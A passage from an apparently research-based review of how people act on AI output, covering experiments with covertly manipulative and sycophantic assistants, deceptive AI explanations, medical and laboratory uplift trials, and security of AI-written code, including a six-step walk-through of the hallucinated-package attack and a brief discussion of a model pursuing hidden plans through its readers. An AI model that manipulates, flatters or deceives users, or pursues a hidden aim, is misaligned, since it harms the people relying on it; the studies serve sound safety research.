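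In the financial scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the simpler manipulative assistant and 28% with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some people made worse choices even after talking to the helpful assistant, which wasn't trying to mislead them, so only the increase above its figures is evidence of manipulation.

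The list of psychological tactics made almost no difference to how often people chose a harmful option, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of participants who used the assistant with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those who used the simpler version. The researchers hadn't asked about hidden motives, so more people may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful, including 87% of those who used the simpler one for financial decisions.

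People may fail to notice that an AI is wrong partly because its false claims often come with plausible explanations. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, asked 1,192 Americans to judge news headlines or trivia statements. After each judgement, participants saw an AI's verdict and could change their minds. About half of the verdicts were deceptive, and some participants also saw a reason for each verdict. Deceptive verdicts with reasons increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than deceptive verdicts alone. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones.

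GPT-3, a much weaker model than current ones, wrote the explanations, although the researchers picked out its better attempts. Their labels were also imperfect. For example, one explanation the paper labels deceptive says that an aircraft's "black box" is bright orange, which is true.

People did pay some attention to the logic, since explanations that failed to support the verdict were less convincing. Akbulut and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment by Landes and colleagues, in which people rarely adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. A deceptive text that argues well from invented facts would be harder to catch, because readers can spot a bad inference from the text alone but need outside information to spot a false claim.

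In the pension experiment, adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference. Participants had the same table of returns and risks as the models and were choosing how much risk to take, so they needed the AI's reasons less than someone judging an unfamiliar headline would.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophantic advice can cause harm without any false facts or instructions to deceive. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, examines how such advice affects people in conflict with someone else. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the researchers first tested 11 models on questions about relationships and other personal dilemmas. On average, the models endorsed the user's behaviour 49% more often than human respondents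 did. When users described harmful or illegal actions, the models endorsed those actions 47% of the time.

More than 2,400 people talked to either a sycophantic AI or a less agreeable one about a conflict. Some discussed a written dilemma and others a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI came away more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were more likely to want to use it again, yet the two groups rated their AIs as equally objective.

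Cheng and colleagues found a possible explanation in the sycophantic AI's replies, which were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A reader might check every statement in such a reply and find nothing to correct, because the problem is what it leaves out. The wording can also sound neutral. In an example from Stanford, a user had misled a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and the model called this unconventional but apparently well meant.

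The study measured what people intended to do and didn't follow up to see whether they apologised, so it doesn't show how many would have acted on advice like the kind the flattering GPT-4o update gave. Some would no doubt have made up anyway, once they had calmed down or the other person had called.

Maier and colleagues also criticised the comparison with human advice, because most of that advice came from Reddit, a discussion site where people tend to be argumentative. They found the same pattern when they compared the AI with ordinary people in a live chat. The AI affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, while human advisors did so in 47%.

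This helps to explain how an AI could be so agreeable without changing donations, since advice that endorses an existing plan mostly leaves people doing what they were going to do. If such advice does harm, it does so by keeping people from reconsidering when they otherwise might have. To detect that, researchers need a comparison group that received more critical advice, as in Cheng and colleagues' study. The human advisors in the lottery experiment were less agreeable than the AI but hardly more critical, since they openly challenged people's plans in only 3% of conversations.

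Flattery may also make people more receptive to advice they disagree with. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, an assistant that flattered the participant in its first message was more likely to change their mind. In the UK trial, people reported following advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them, although its overall level of sycophancy made no clear difference. The researchers didn't control when the model used flattery in either study, so something else about those conversations may explain the results.

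### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the advisor was trying to do, what the researchers measured and what participants stood to gain or lose.

| Study | Advisor's instructions | What the researchers measured | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Help with a personal problem | Reported action weeks later | The participant's own life |
| Maier and colleagues | Discuss the decision | A binding choice | Part of a possible £97 prize |
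| Choi and colleagues | Recommend a portfolio | A choice before and after advice | A small bonus |
| Jones and colleagues | Argue for an assigned answer | A stated answer | No reward for accuracy |
| Sabour and colleagues | Help, or covertly steer | Ratings of imaginary options | Nothing outside the experiment |
| Cheng and colleagues | Agree readily, or less readily | Beliefs and intentions | No action required |

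People accepted bad advice most often in experiments where the advisor pushed them and they lost nothing by choosing wrong. The pension experiment found a clear effect even though it paid a bonus, so money does not make people immune to AI advice. Each group in that experiment received a different, specific recommendation, whereas the AI in the lottery experiment mostly went along with what people wanted.

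For ethical reasons, no experiment in this section secretly gave people harmful advice and then recorded what they did in their own lives. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out harmful messages, and Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions and explained the deception afterwards. The 48% who believed a consistently wrong assistant and the 75.6% who reported acting on advice can't be multiplied to estimate how many people would act on harmful advice, because the first figure comes from students doing puzzles and the second from people who mostly received sensible suggestions. People facing a real loss might check more carefully than the students did, though anxiety or lack of time could make them check less.

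The strength of people's existing views also matters. Most people have some idea of how much they want to give to charity, and in the lottery experiment the amount they named before the conversation predicted their final choice very well. Few people have firm views on how to divide a pension among eleven products. Similarly, Sabour and colleagues found that people moved to harmful options more often in financial decisions (49%, averaged over the three assistants) than in emotional ones (32%).

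Jones and colleagues combined their four experiments to examine this more closely. Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they were right. As people's confidence in their original answer rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated chance of persuading someone whose answer was correct fell from 82% to 60%. For someone whose answer was wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. The AI was therefore about equally persuasive whether it argued for the truth or a falsehood among people who were 50% confident, but about 17 percentage points more successful when arguing for the truth among people who were 90% confident.

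This is encouraging because it means people who know something can often defend it. But people usually consult a chatbot about things they don't know, and confidence is an unreliable sign of knowledge. In the same experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

People who resist advice can also misjudge it. In the pension experiment, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's recommendation. By the researchers' calculation, this was true for only 3%. Those who believed this revised their portfolios as much as everyone else, but less of the change was toward the AI's recommendation.

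Jones and colleagues found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were more often right to begin with, but no harder to persuade. People who enjoyed effortful thinking, as measured by a questionnaire, were slightly harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation in their score.

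## Trials in which people carry out written instructions

A reader who trusts a chatbot completely may still get much less from it than it could have given. They may leave out the symptom that matters, pick the wrong item from a list, or spoil the fourth step of a procedure they fully intended to follow. The loss between instruction and execution is the share of a model's ability that disappears in this way:

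loss = 1 − (success rate when a person does the work / success rate when the model does it alone)

If a model succeeds 90% of the time alone and people using it succeed 45% of the time (invented figures), half of the model's success rate is lost. Two large randomised trials published in February 2026 give some idea of how large this loss is in practice. In one, members of the public used chatbots to decide what to do about an illness. In the other, beginners used them to do laboratory work. On the main measures, people with a chatbot did no better than people without one in either trial.

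### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run from the University of Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and revised each one until they agreed on the right response, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

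The researchers then gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two scenarios each and asked them to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice. Three groups talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

The models did better alone than people did when using them. Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Their success rates were therefore at least 64% lower for conditions and 21% lower for the level of care. The 21% understates the gap, because someone guessing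 among the five levels would be right 20% of the time. If those 20 percentage points are subtracted from both rates, people's rate is at least a third lower than the models'.

The control group, who looked things up for themselves, chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users did. But their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, which implies a success rate between 40% and 50%.

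The 64% figure needs some caution. The models working alone received a complete description written by doctors, which real patients don't have. The scoring also ignored wrong guesses, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of a match, and participants named only 1.33 on average. Neither point affects the comparison with the control group, which read the same scenarios and was scored the same way, so that result is more reliable.

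A bigger limitation is the age of the models, since the trial ran from August to October 2024 and the models it used are now very old. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine having the symptoms. A real patient can say where it hurts and has more reason to get the answer right, but may also be frightened or in pain.

### Where the right answers went

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions that the chatbots mentioned. The table compares these conditions with the answers the models gave when they had the whole scenario.

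| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Out of 100 cases, the models could have named a relevant condition in about 95 and did so in conversation in about 69, but participants included one in their final answers in fewer than 35.

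Incomplete questions explain much of the fall from 95 to 69. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest anything else. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors interview them.

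The fall from 69 to under 35 happened after the chatbot had given a correct answer. It typically mentioned two or three conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones than if they had picked at random. One explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Participants discarded correct advice because they couldn't recognise it, which is much the same reason that people in the persuasion experiments accepted wrong advice.

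The models also made mistakes in conversation. In two of the 30 cases, the chatbot began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In another conversation, it recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line. The formula counts all of these mistakes as loss, although some of them arise because the model handles ordinary people's writing poorly. Some users steered the conversation away from a mistake.

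Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. Their scores were almost no help in predicting which scenarios real people would find hard. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would have missed most of the problem.

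### A system that asks its own questions

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system that seeks the facts it needs rather than waiting for the patient to volunteer them. Lapid (2026) explains in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that the system simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask, what to look for in the examination and which tests to order, and revise their theories as results come in.

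*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A separate language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case details and reveals them only in response to questions. Whoever is being tested must decide what to ask, which medical tests to order, and when to commit to a diagnosis.

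Microsoft's system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, so the study doesn't compare the system with a team of specialists.

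In the Oxford trial, the chatbots did worse because people left things out. Microsoft's system had to obtain the facts itself and mostly succeeded, which is good evidence that incomplete questions are a fixable problem. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Lapid that no patient had ever come to him "with a nice summary".

The Gatekeeper is much easier to deal with than a real patient, though. It has the whole case to hand and answers what it is asked without embarrassment, and nobody has to turn up for a blood test. Oxford's simulated patients had similar advantages, and tests with them greatly overestimated how well real people would do. Microsoft's test also stops at the diagnosis, before anyone has to understand it, believe it or act on it. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to the system while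 physicians assess them independently.

Someone other than the patient can also supply the medical details a model needs. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, in which a model diagnosed patients from their hospital records. In the article's opening example, the model identifies a history of lupus as a possible reason why a patient with a blood clot is getting worse. The lupus was already in the record, but a patient typing into a chatbot might not think to mention it.

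A system like Microsoft's could meet a text-only restriction, since writing "order this blood test" operates no device. But the person using it makes far fewer decisions than the Oxford participants, who chose what to reveal, which suggestion to believe and what to do next. A patient who only answers questions and goes where the system sends them has little chance to introduce errors or to object. Designs that reduce these errors will therefore tend to widen the range of actions the system can effectively take, even if it produces only text.

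### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The Oxford participants chose an answer on a screen and did not have to carry out a treatment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested hands-on laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five biology tasks that require skills with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

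The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. They then worked on their own, with a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample had come from.

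The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). One more success in the language-model group would have made the two rates nearly equal.

The trial had too few successes to estimate the effect precisely. The completion rate with language models could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without them, so the models could have been a serious hindrance or a large benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. At the rates that occurred, a trial of this size would fail to detect a doubling of the odds of success about two-thirds of the time.

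Other measures suggest that language models may have helped. People who had them succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. On the core task with the most successes, the language-model group succeeded more often (68.8% against 55.3%) and about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the language-model group reached every step but one. After seeing how few people had finished, they pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By that analysis, there is about an 86% chance that the models help at all.

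For those models and beginners, a modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a transformative one unlikely. This contrasts sharply with the models' test scores. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

The trial compared people who had language models with people who didn't, so it shows how much the text added but not how much was lost between instruction and execution. The difference between that score and the 5.2% doesn't measure the loss, because answering written questions better than an expert isn't the same as completing the experiment. Measuring it would require letting a model do the same laboratory work directly, through robots, and counting how often it succeeded.

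### Bad advice and clumsy hands

One popular explanation for the result is tacit skill, the know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. For example, a cook can't learn from a written recipe how properly kneaded dough feels. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation, since videos can show techniques that are hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, participants with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

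However, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed this too. On one task, participants with language models first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

This weakens the trial as evidence that people spoil good instructions, because even a perfectly skilled participant would have failed after following wrong advice. Developers are also already fixing the wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that advice of this kind from AI models became more accurate between the mid-2025 models and those of 2026. Repeating the trial with current models might therefore produce a noticeably different result, even if participants were just as clumsy.

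The Oxford trial gives a reason not to expect too much from accuracy alone. Its chatbots could already name a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge would hardly have helped. They lacked a way to convey that knowledge so that participants used it in their answers.

### Which losses could shrink

Better questioning should reduce the loss from incomplete descriptions, but it has to start from a good list of possible conditions, because a doctor who hasn't thought of a condition won't ask about its symptoms. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues found models strong on the final diagnosis but weaker at drawing up that list. Microsoft's simulated panel may partly remedy that weakness.

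People should also misread answers less often if a chatbot gives one clear recommendation instead of several. But they would be more likely to follow a wrong answer, because they would no longer see the alternatives that Karnofsky wanted his tool to display, although the Oxford participants show how poorly people may choose among alternatives.

A text-only system usually can't see what its reader has done. If a step goes wrong and nobody notices, the remaining steps are wasted. Suppose each step succeeds with probability s. If it fails, the person notices with probability c and tries again. The chance of eventually getting the step right is

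s / (1 − (1 − s)c)

The earlier example of five steps with a 60% chance each assumed that people notice none of their mistakes (c = 0). If they notice 80% of them and repeat those steps, the chance for each step rises to 88% and the chance for all five rises from about 8% to about 53%, with no change in the instructions or in people's manual skill. This assumes that people can repeat a step without consequences, which is roughly true of a laboratory exercise with unlimited attempts but often untrue of work on a boiler or a patient.

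Photographs are the obvious way to raise c, and the laboratory trial allowed them, but 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded one. Those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed on the one task the researchers could analyse this way. Perhaps people didn't know when a picture would be useful, or the models of the time couldn't tell from it what was wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw laboratory data, because real work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images that published figures leave out. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short.

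Tacit skill is probably the hardest obstacle for a system that only produces text to overcome. Practice with language models might help people with the other obstacles, but there is little evidence of that so far. In the laboratory trial, neither earlier experience with language models nor heavier use of them made a detectable difference on the task the researchers analysed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a later, larger study that compared a pre-release model with internet access, using 527 teams of non-experts. In case experience did matter, the study's designers tried to spread experienced users of language models evenly across the groups.

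Most of the difficulty with tacit skill disappears when the reader is an expert. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts also ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, which might explain why language models seem to speed up the work of trained researchers. But an expert who is able to carry out an instruction properly can still wrongly decide to ignore it. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI's help than without it, and another in which physicians made only slightly better diagnoses with a language model. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the professionals using it.

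Doctors who stick to their own judgment lose accuracy when the model is right, but they also stop some of its errors. If developers persuade doctors to defer to the model more often, they will recover some of the lost accuracy and let through some of those errors.

### Harmful instructions and half-finished ones

Both harmful and helpful instructions lose some of their effect when people carry them out. A person trying to do something dangerous also asks incomplete questions, misreads the replies and does the physical work clumsily, which is why researchers concerned about the misuse of biology run trials with beginners.

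A model with an unwanted aim has a further difficulty, because its readers don't share the aim. Someone trying to fix a boiler will notice that it's still cold and try again, but they won't correct a mistake that frustrates a purpose they don't know about. Long hidden plans should therefore lose more than ordinary instructions do when people carry them out. A hidden flaw in a single pasted command is hardly affected, since the reader needs no skill to run it.

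The trials also measured the chatbots' ordinary answers, which nobody had selected for their effect on a particular reader. A system that tailored its text to help a beginner complete a procedure, with simpler steps and frequent checks, might do much better than the chatbots in either trial. The results are a good guide to what happens when people consult a model in the usual way, but not to T(G), the most that any text could achieve.

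People who miss or garble part of an instruction are less likely to get the planned result, but they may cause harm that nobody planned. If each of the five steps has a 60% chance of success and people stop at the first one that fails, about 8% finish the job, 40% fail at the first step, and the other 52% stop partway. Someone switching medicines may stop the old one and miss the line about starting the new one. Someone restoring a database may delete the damaged copy and then discover that the backup won't load.

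Small differences in a conversation can be just as dangerous. Two of the Oxford participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who followed that second piece of advice exactly could have died.

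## Studies of AI-written code, in the laboratory and in public software

Code avoids nearly all of the losses seen in the medical and laboratory trials, because a computer runs even the lines that nobody read. Code is therefore the kind of text closest to direct action, since only any review and the decision to run it come in between.

People can easily rush both reading AI-written code and deciding to run it. A script that takes five minutes to read may take a second to run, so running it is the quickest way to find out whether it works. Unlike a one-time repair, code can also keep running after someone decides to use it. A website runs the same faulty line for every visitor until someone replaces it.

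### Professional developers with and without an assistant

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks that called for security features. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then running on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages, with the user's permission. The researchers told all the developers that they would judge the code on both security and whether it worked.

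Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot. For example, none of the 44 connection programs checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could pose as the server. Most also used outdated encryption or did not specify a version (19 of 22 without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it).

This was a demanding standard, because a program had to avoid every mistake on the researchers' list. The two groups made nearly the same mistakes, so the study gives no reason to think that Copilot made the code less secure. Copilot did help developers finish the Gmail program. With it, 20 of 22 got the program working, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in an average of 62 minutes.

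That success has a side effect. An insecure program that doesn't run can't leak anyone's email. With Copilot, 20 developers ended up with a Gmail program that worked and was insecure, twice as many as without it. The share of flawed programs stayed the same, but the number that someone could put to use doubled. (Some of the other developers would presumably have finished if they had had more time.)

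Earlier experiments with Codex, a now-obsolete OpenAI coding model, had conflicting results. According to Mousavi and colleagues, Perry and colleagues found in 2023 that people using Codex wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate how secure their code was. Sandoval and colleagues found that Codex increased critical security bugs by at most 10%.

Overconfidence was also common in the 2026 study, both with and without AI. Of the 44 developers, eight recognised that the program they had written without Copilot was insecure, and three recognised that the one they had written with Copilot was insecure. This difference could be due to chance.

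### Security as an afterthought

Developers could have improved some of these programs by asking Copilot about security. Only two of the 44 deliberately raised the subject. One of them had received code that accepted any certificate, and Copilot corrected it when he asked for a second look. The researchers later added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations. Copilot then fixed the encryption version in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing check of the server's name in 42%, but it never mentioned three protections that were missing from the Gmail programs.

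Developers who know about security don't necessarily ask an AI about it. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers about how they keep code secure and then watched 14 of them program with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request, although they had just been discussing it. Only two found security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed that some code for editing profiles took the user's identity from the request, which would let anyone edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The two had different amounts of experience, and experience didn't predict who would miss a problem.

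Bappy and colleagues concluded that attention to security moves from writing code to reviewing it. A developer writing a profile page by hand has to decide where the user's identity comes from, but with a generated page has to notice that the code already includes that decision. Review also comes late, when the program seems to work and the developer wants to move on. The study was small, though, and the engineers weren't writing for real users. One said he wouldn't have been satisfied with the same result in his job.

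### From an invented name to an installed package

A careful reader could spot a missing identity check in the code itself. A hallucinated package is harder to spot because its name looks like any other, and the danger depends on what somebody has uploaded under that name. Churilov describes the attack in six steps:

1. An attacker puts many programming questions to a model and collects the package names in its answers that don't exist.
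2. The attacker registers some of these names, which is free, and uploads malicious packages under them.
3. A developer asks the same model, or a related one, a similar question.
4. The model's answer includes one of the names.
5. The developer runs the install command, and pip or npm downloads the attacker's package.
6. The attacker's code runs on the developer's computer.

The attacker exploits the model's error without contacting the developer or tampering with the model. If nobody has registered the name, the fifth step ends with an error message and does no harm. Once the attacker has registered it, the installation succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

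Churilov put about 40,000 questions on Python and JavaScript to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which produced 199,840 answers. In November 2026, he checked the package names against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that didn't exist when the model answered, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one such mention. The best commercial models of 2024 had similar rates, but open models then averaged 21.7% of mentions.

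The models in this study answered without looking anything up. A model that could query the registry might avoid many of these mistakes, so restricting a system to text can make this kind of error more common.

Models do even worse when the user supplies the false name. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models impossible requests, including requests to use packages that don't exist. The largest model made up an answer to all 22 requests involving nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. One answer included an install command, a list of settings and a tip about keeping passwords safe. Another model attributed an invented package to Microsoft, which gives the reader a reason not to check. The models caught misspelled names 86% of the time but went along with correctly spelled fictional ones 94% of the time.

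So far, attackers seem to have made little use of these opportunities. The five models in Churilov's study invented 2,282 different names, and people registered 25 of them, or about 1%, within roughly six months. One of the 25 contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the other 22. Some of those may be harmless, since researchers and security companies also register such names to keep attackers out. If the registered names came up as often as the rest, only about one answer in 3,400 would have included a name that someone later registered.

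But the 1% counts only the names that people have registered, and an attacker could register more. 104 of the invented names came from all five models. These were less than 5% of the invented names but made up 42% of the models' mentions of nonexistent packages (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered all 104 could reach users of four companies' models at once, and roughly 1% of answers to questions like these would point to the attacker's packages.

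The registries would block part of that attack. Outsiders can't register four of the 16 npm names on the list, and PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left only 41 names available from an earlier, longer list. Churilov's list was also accidentally public for six months with no detectable rise in registrations, but the test could have detected only a large rise, from 1% to about 10%.

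At least 23 of the package names that models suggest had previously hosted malware, which the registries later removed, and npm now holds 13 of those names with placeholder packages. The attackers may not have got the names from a model, because more than half of the 104 shared names are one character away from a real package's name, and attackers were registering likely misspellings long before language models existed.

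The danger from any one install command therefore seems small at present, largely because few attackers have tried. Finding that a package exists under that name is no reassurance, since an attacker may have put it there. It would be more informative to check who published the package, how long ago, and whether established projects use it.

### Finding AI-written code in public projects

Researchers know which code an AI model wrote in a laboratory study, but they have to work it out when they study public software. Their results can then be no more reliable than their method of identifying AI-written code.

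For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in February 2024 for comments in which developers credited an AI tool, with phrases like "by ChatGPT". They treated the code below each comment as AI-written and ran CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of security weakness, on 7,703 files. CodeQL found no weaknesses in 87.9% of the files. Python files had weaknesses about twice as often as JavaScript files.

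Developers have little reason to credit ChatGPT falsely, so it probably contributed to most of these files. But the comments don't show how much the developers changed, and people who credit an AI tool may differ from those who don't. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that the scan also didn't compare the files with human-written code that served the same purpose. More than 90% of the files came from versions of ChatGPT from before March 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

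The 87.9% of files in which CodeQL reported no flaws may still be vulnerable, because a clean scan is weak evidence of security. *Broken by Default* (2026) ran a later version of CodeQL on 90 AI-written programs whose vulnerabilities a theorem prover had confirmed, and CodeQL flagged none of them. It does find other kinds of flaw, since it reported more than 4,000 in Schreiber and Tippe's files.

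In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead guessed authorship from the code itself. They examined changes to 1,000 popular GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to entries in CVE, a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. They used a detector to label each piece of code as human or AI-written. In tests on code of known origin, the detector was right 72% of the time. The published results imply that it correctly labelled 72% of AI-written files but mislabelled about 29% of human-written ones.

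If the detector makes mistakes at the same rates in real projects, one can correct for them:

true AI share = (share labelled AI − 0.29) / (0.72 − 0.29)

The detector labelled 45% of TypeScript files as AI-written, which would mean a true share of about 37%. It labelled 25% of Java files as AI-written, and the formula gives a negative share for these, because the detector would be expected to flag more than 25% even if people had written every file. Its error rates must therefore be different in real projects, and nobody knows what they are.

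The human code in the tests dated from 2008 to 2010, so the detector may partly be distinguishing old code from new. It also estimates AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, which is hard to believe because ChatGPT did not come out until the end of that year.

These doubts also apply to the study's security findings. Vulnerabilities in code labelled as AI-written were about as severe as those in code labelled as human-written, but attackers could exploit more of them over a network (86.8% compared with 80.8%). Because so many labels are wrong, each group contains a lot of code that belongs in the other, which could hide real differences. The network result could also arise if the detector tends to label website code as AI-written.

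Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used a much more reliable method to identify AI-written code. Developers save their work in "commits", which are sets of changes with a record of who made them, and many AI tools sign this record as author or co-author. The researchers found 302,600 commits signed this way in 6,299 projects. They checked a random sample by hand, and all 99 signatures that they could verify were correct. A signature shows that an AI tool took part, though not that it wrote every line, and the method misses AI-written code that nobody signed. Some of these tools can also edit a project directly, so the results aren't limited to text that a person copied from a chat.

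Liu and colleagues ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit to see which problems it had added. About 9% of commits added at least one problem, and together they added 484,366. Most of these (89.3%) were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make a program harder to maintain but don't usually break it. Another 6.0% were likely to make the program fail, and 4.7% were security problems or risky coding practices that could become security problems. The researchers reviewed a sample of the problems the checkers reported and judged 86% of them to be real.

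AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about one and a half times as many security problems as they removed. This may be because a code smell such as an unused variable is obvious from the file, while a security problem often depends on how other parts of the program use the code.

Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The figure was about the same for problems less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). This suggests that developers remove most problems fairly soon and leave many of the others indefinitely. In one case, Copilot replaced a number in a test script for Intel's depth cameras with a named constant but didn't define the constant. The script failed until a maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

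### Comparisons with human-written code

Liu and colleagues didn't compare these commits with human ones, because so many developers use AI without leaving a trace. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) attempted the comparison by matching code that was probably AI-written with human code. The two were similar in structure, and which was more secure depended on the programming language. Commits involving AI needed more modification later.

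*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found signs that AI code causes less trouble than human code. Developers reverted, or undid, 1.1% of commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rate 32% lower than for human commits. For all three agents compared, human bug fixes followed an AI commit to the same file less often than chance would predict.

Differences in the type of work may explain part of this. Claude Code's commits mentioned fixing a bug 1.32 times as often as human commits did, and a small repair may be less likely to cause problems than a new feature. Reverts and bug fixes also reveal only the flaws that someone noticed. People notice a crash quickly, but a program that never checks a server's identity may seem to work normally until someone attacks it.

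An older test avoided this problem by starting from known vulnerabilities. According to Mousavi and colleagues, Asare and colleagues gave Copilot programming situations in which people had written vulnerable code, and it reproduced the same vulnerability about a third of the time. It may also have introduced other vulnerabilities.

Together, these comparisons don't show that AI-written code is generally worse than what people would have written. But a single model can write code for far more projects than any programmer could, so its mistakes may be much more widespread.

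### The same flaw in unrelated projects

Wang and colleagues found nearly identical insecure code in projects that had no developers in common. They suggest that the developers used the same models. Since their detector often mislabels code, some of these copies may have come from another source, such as an online tutorial.

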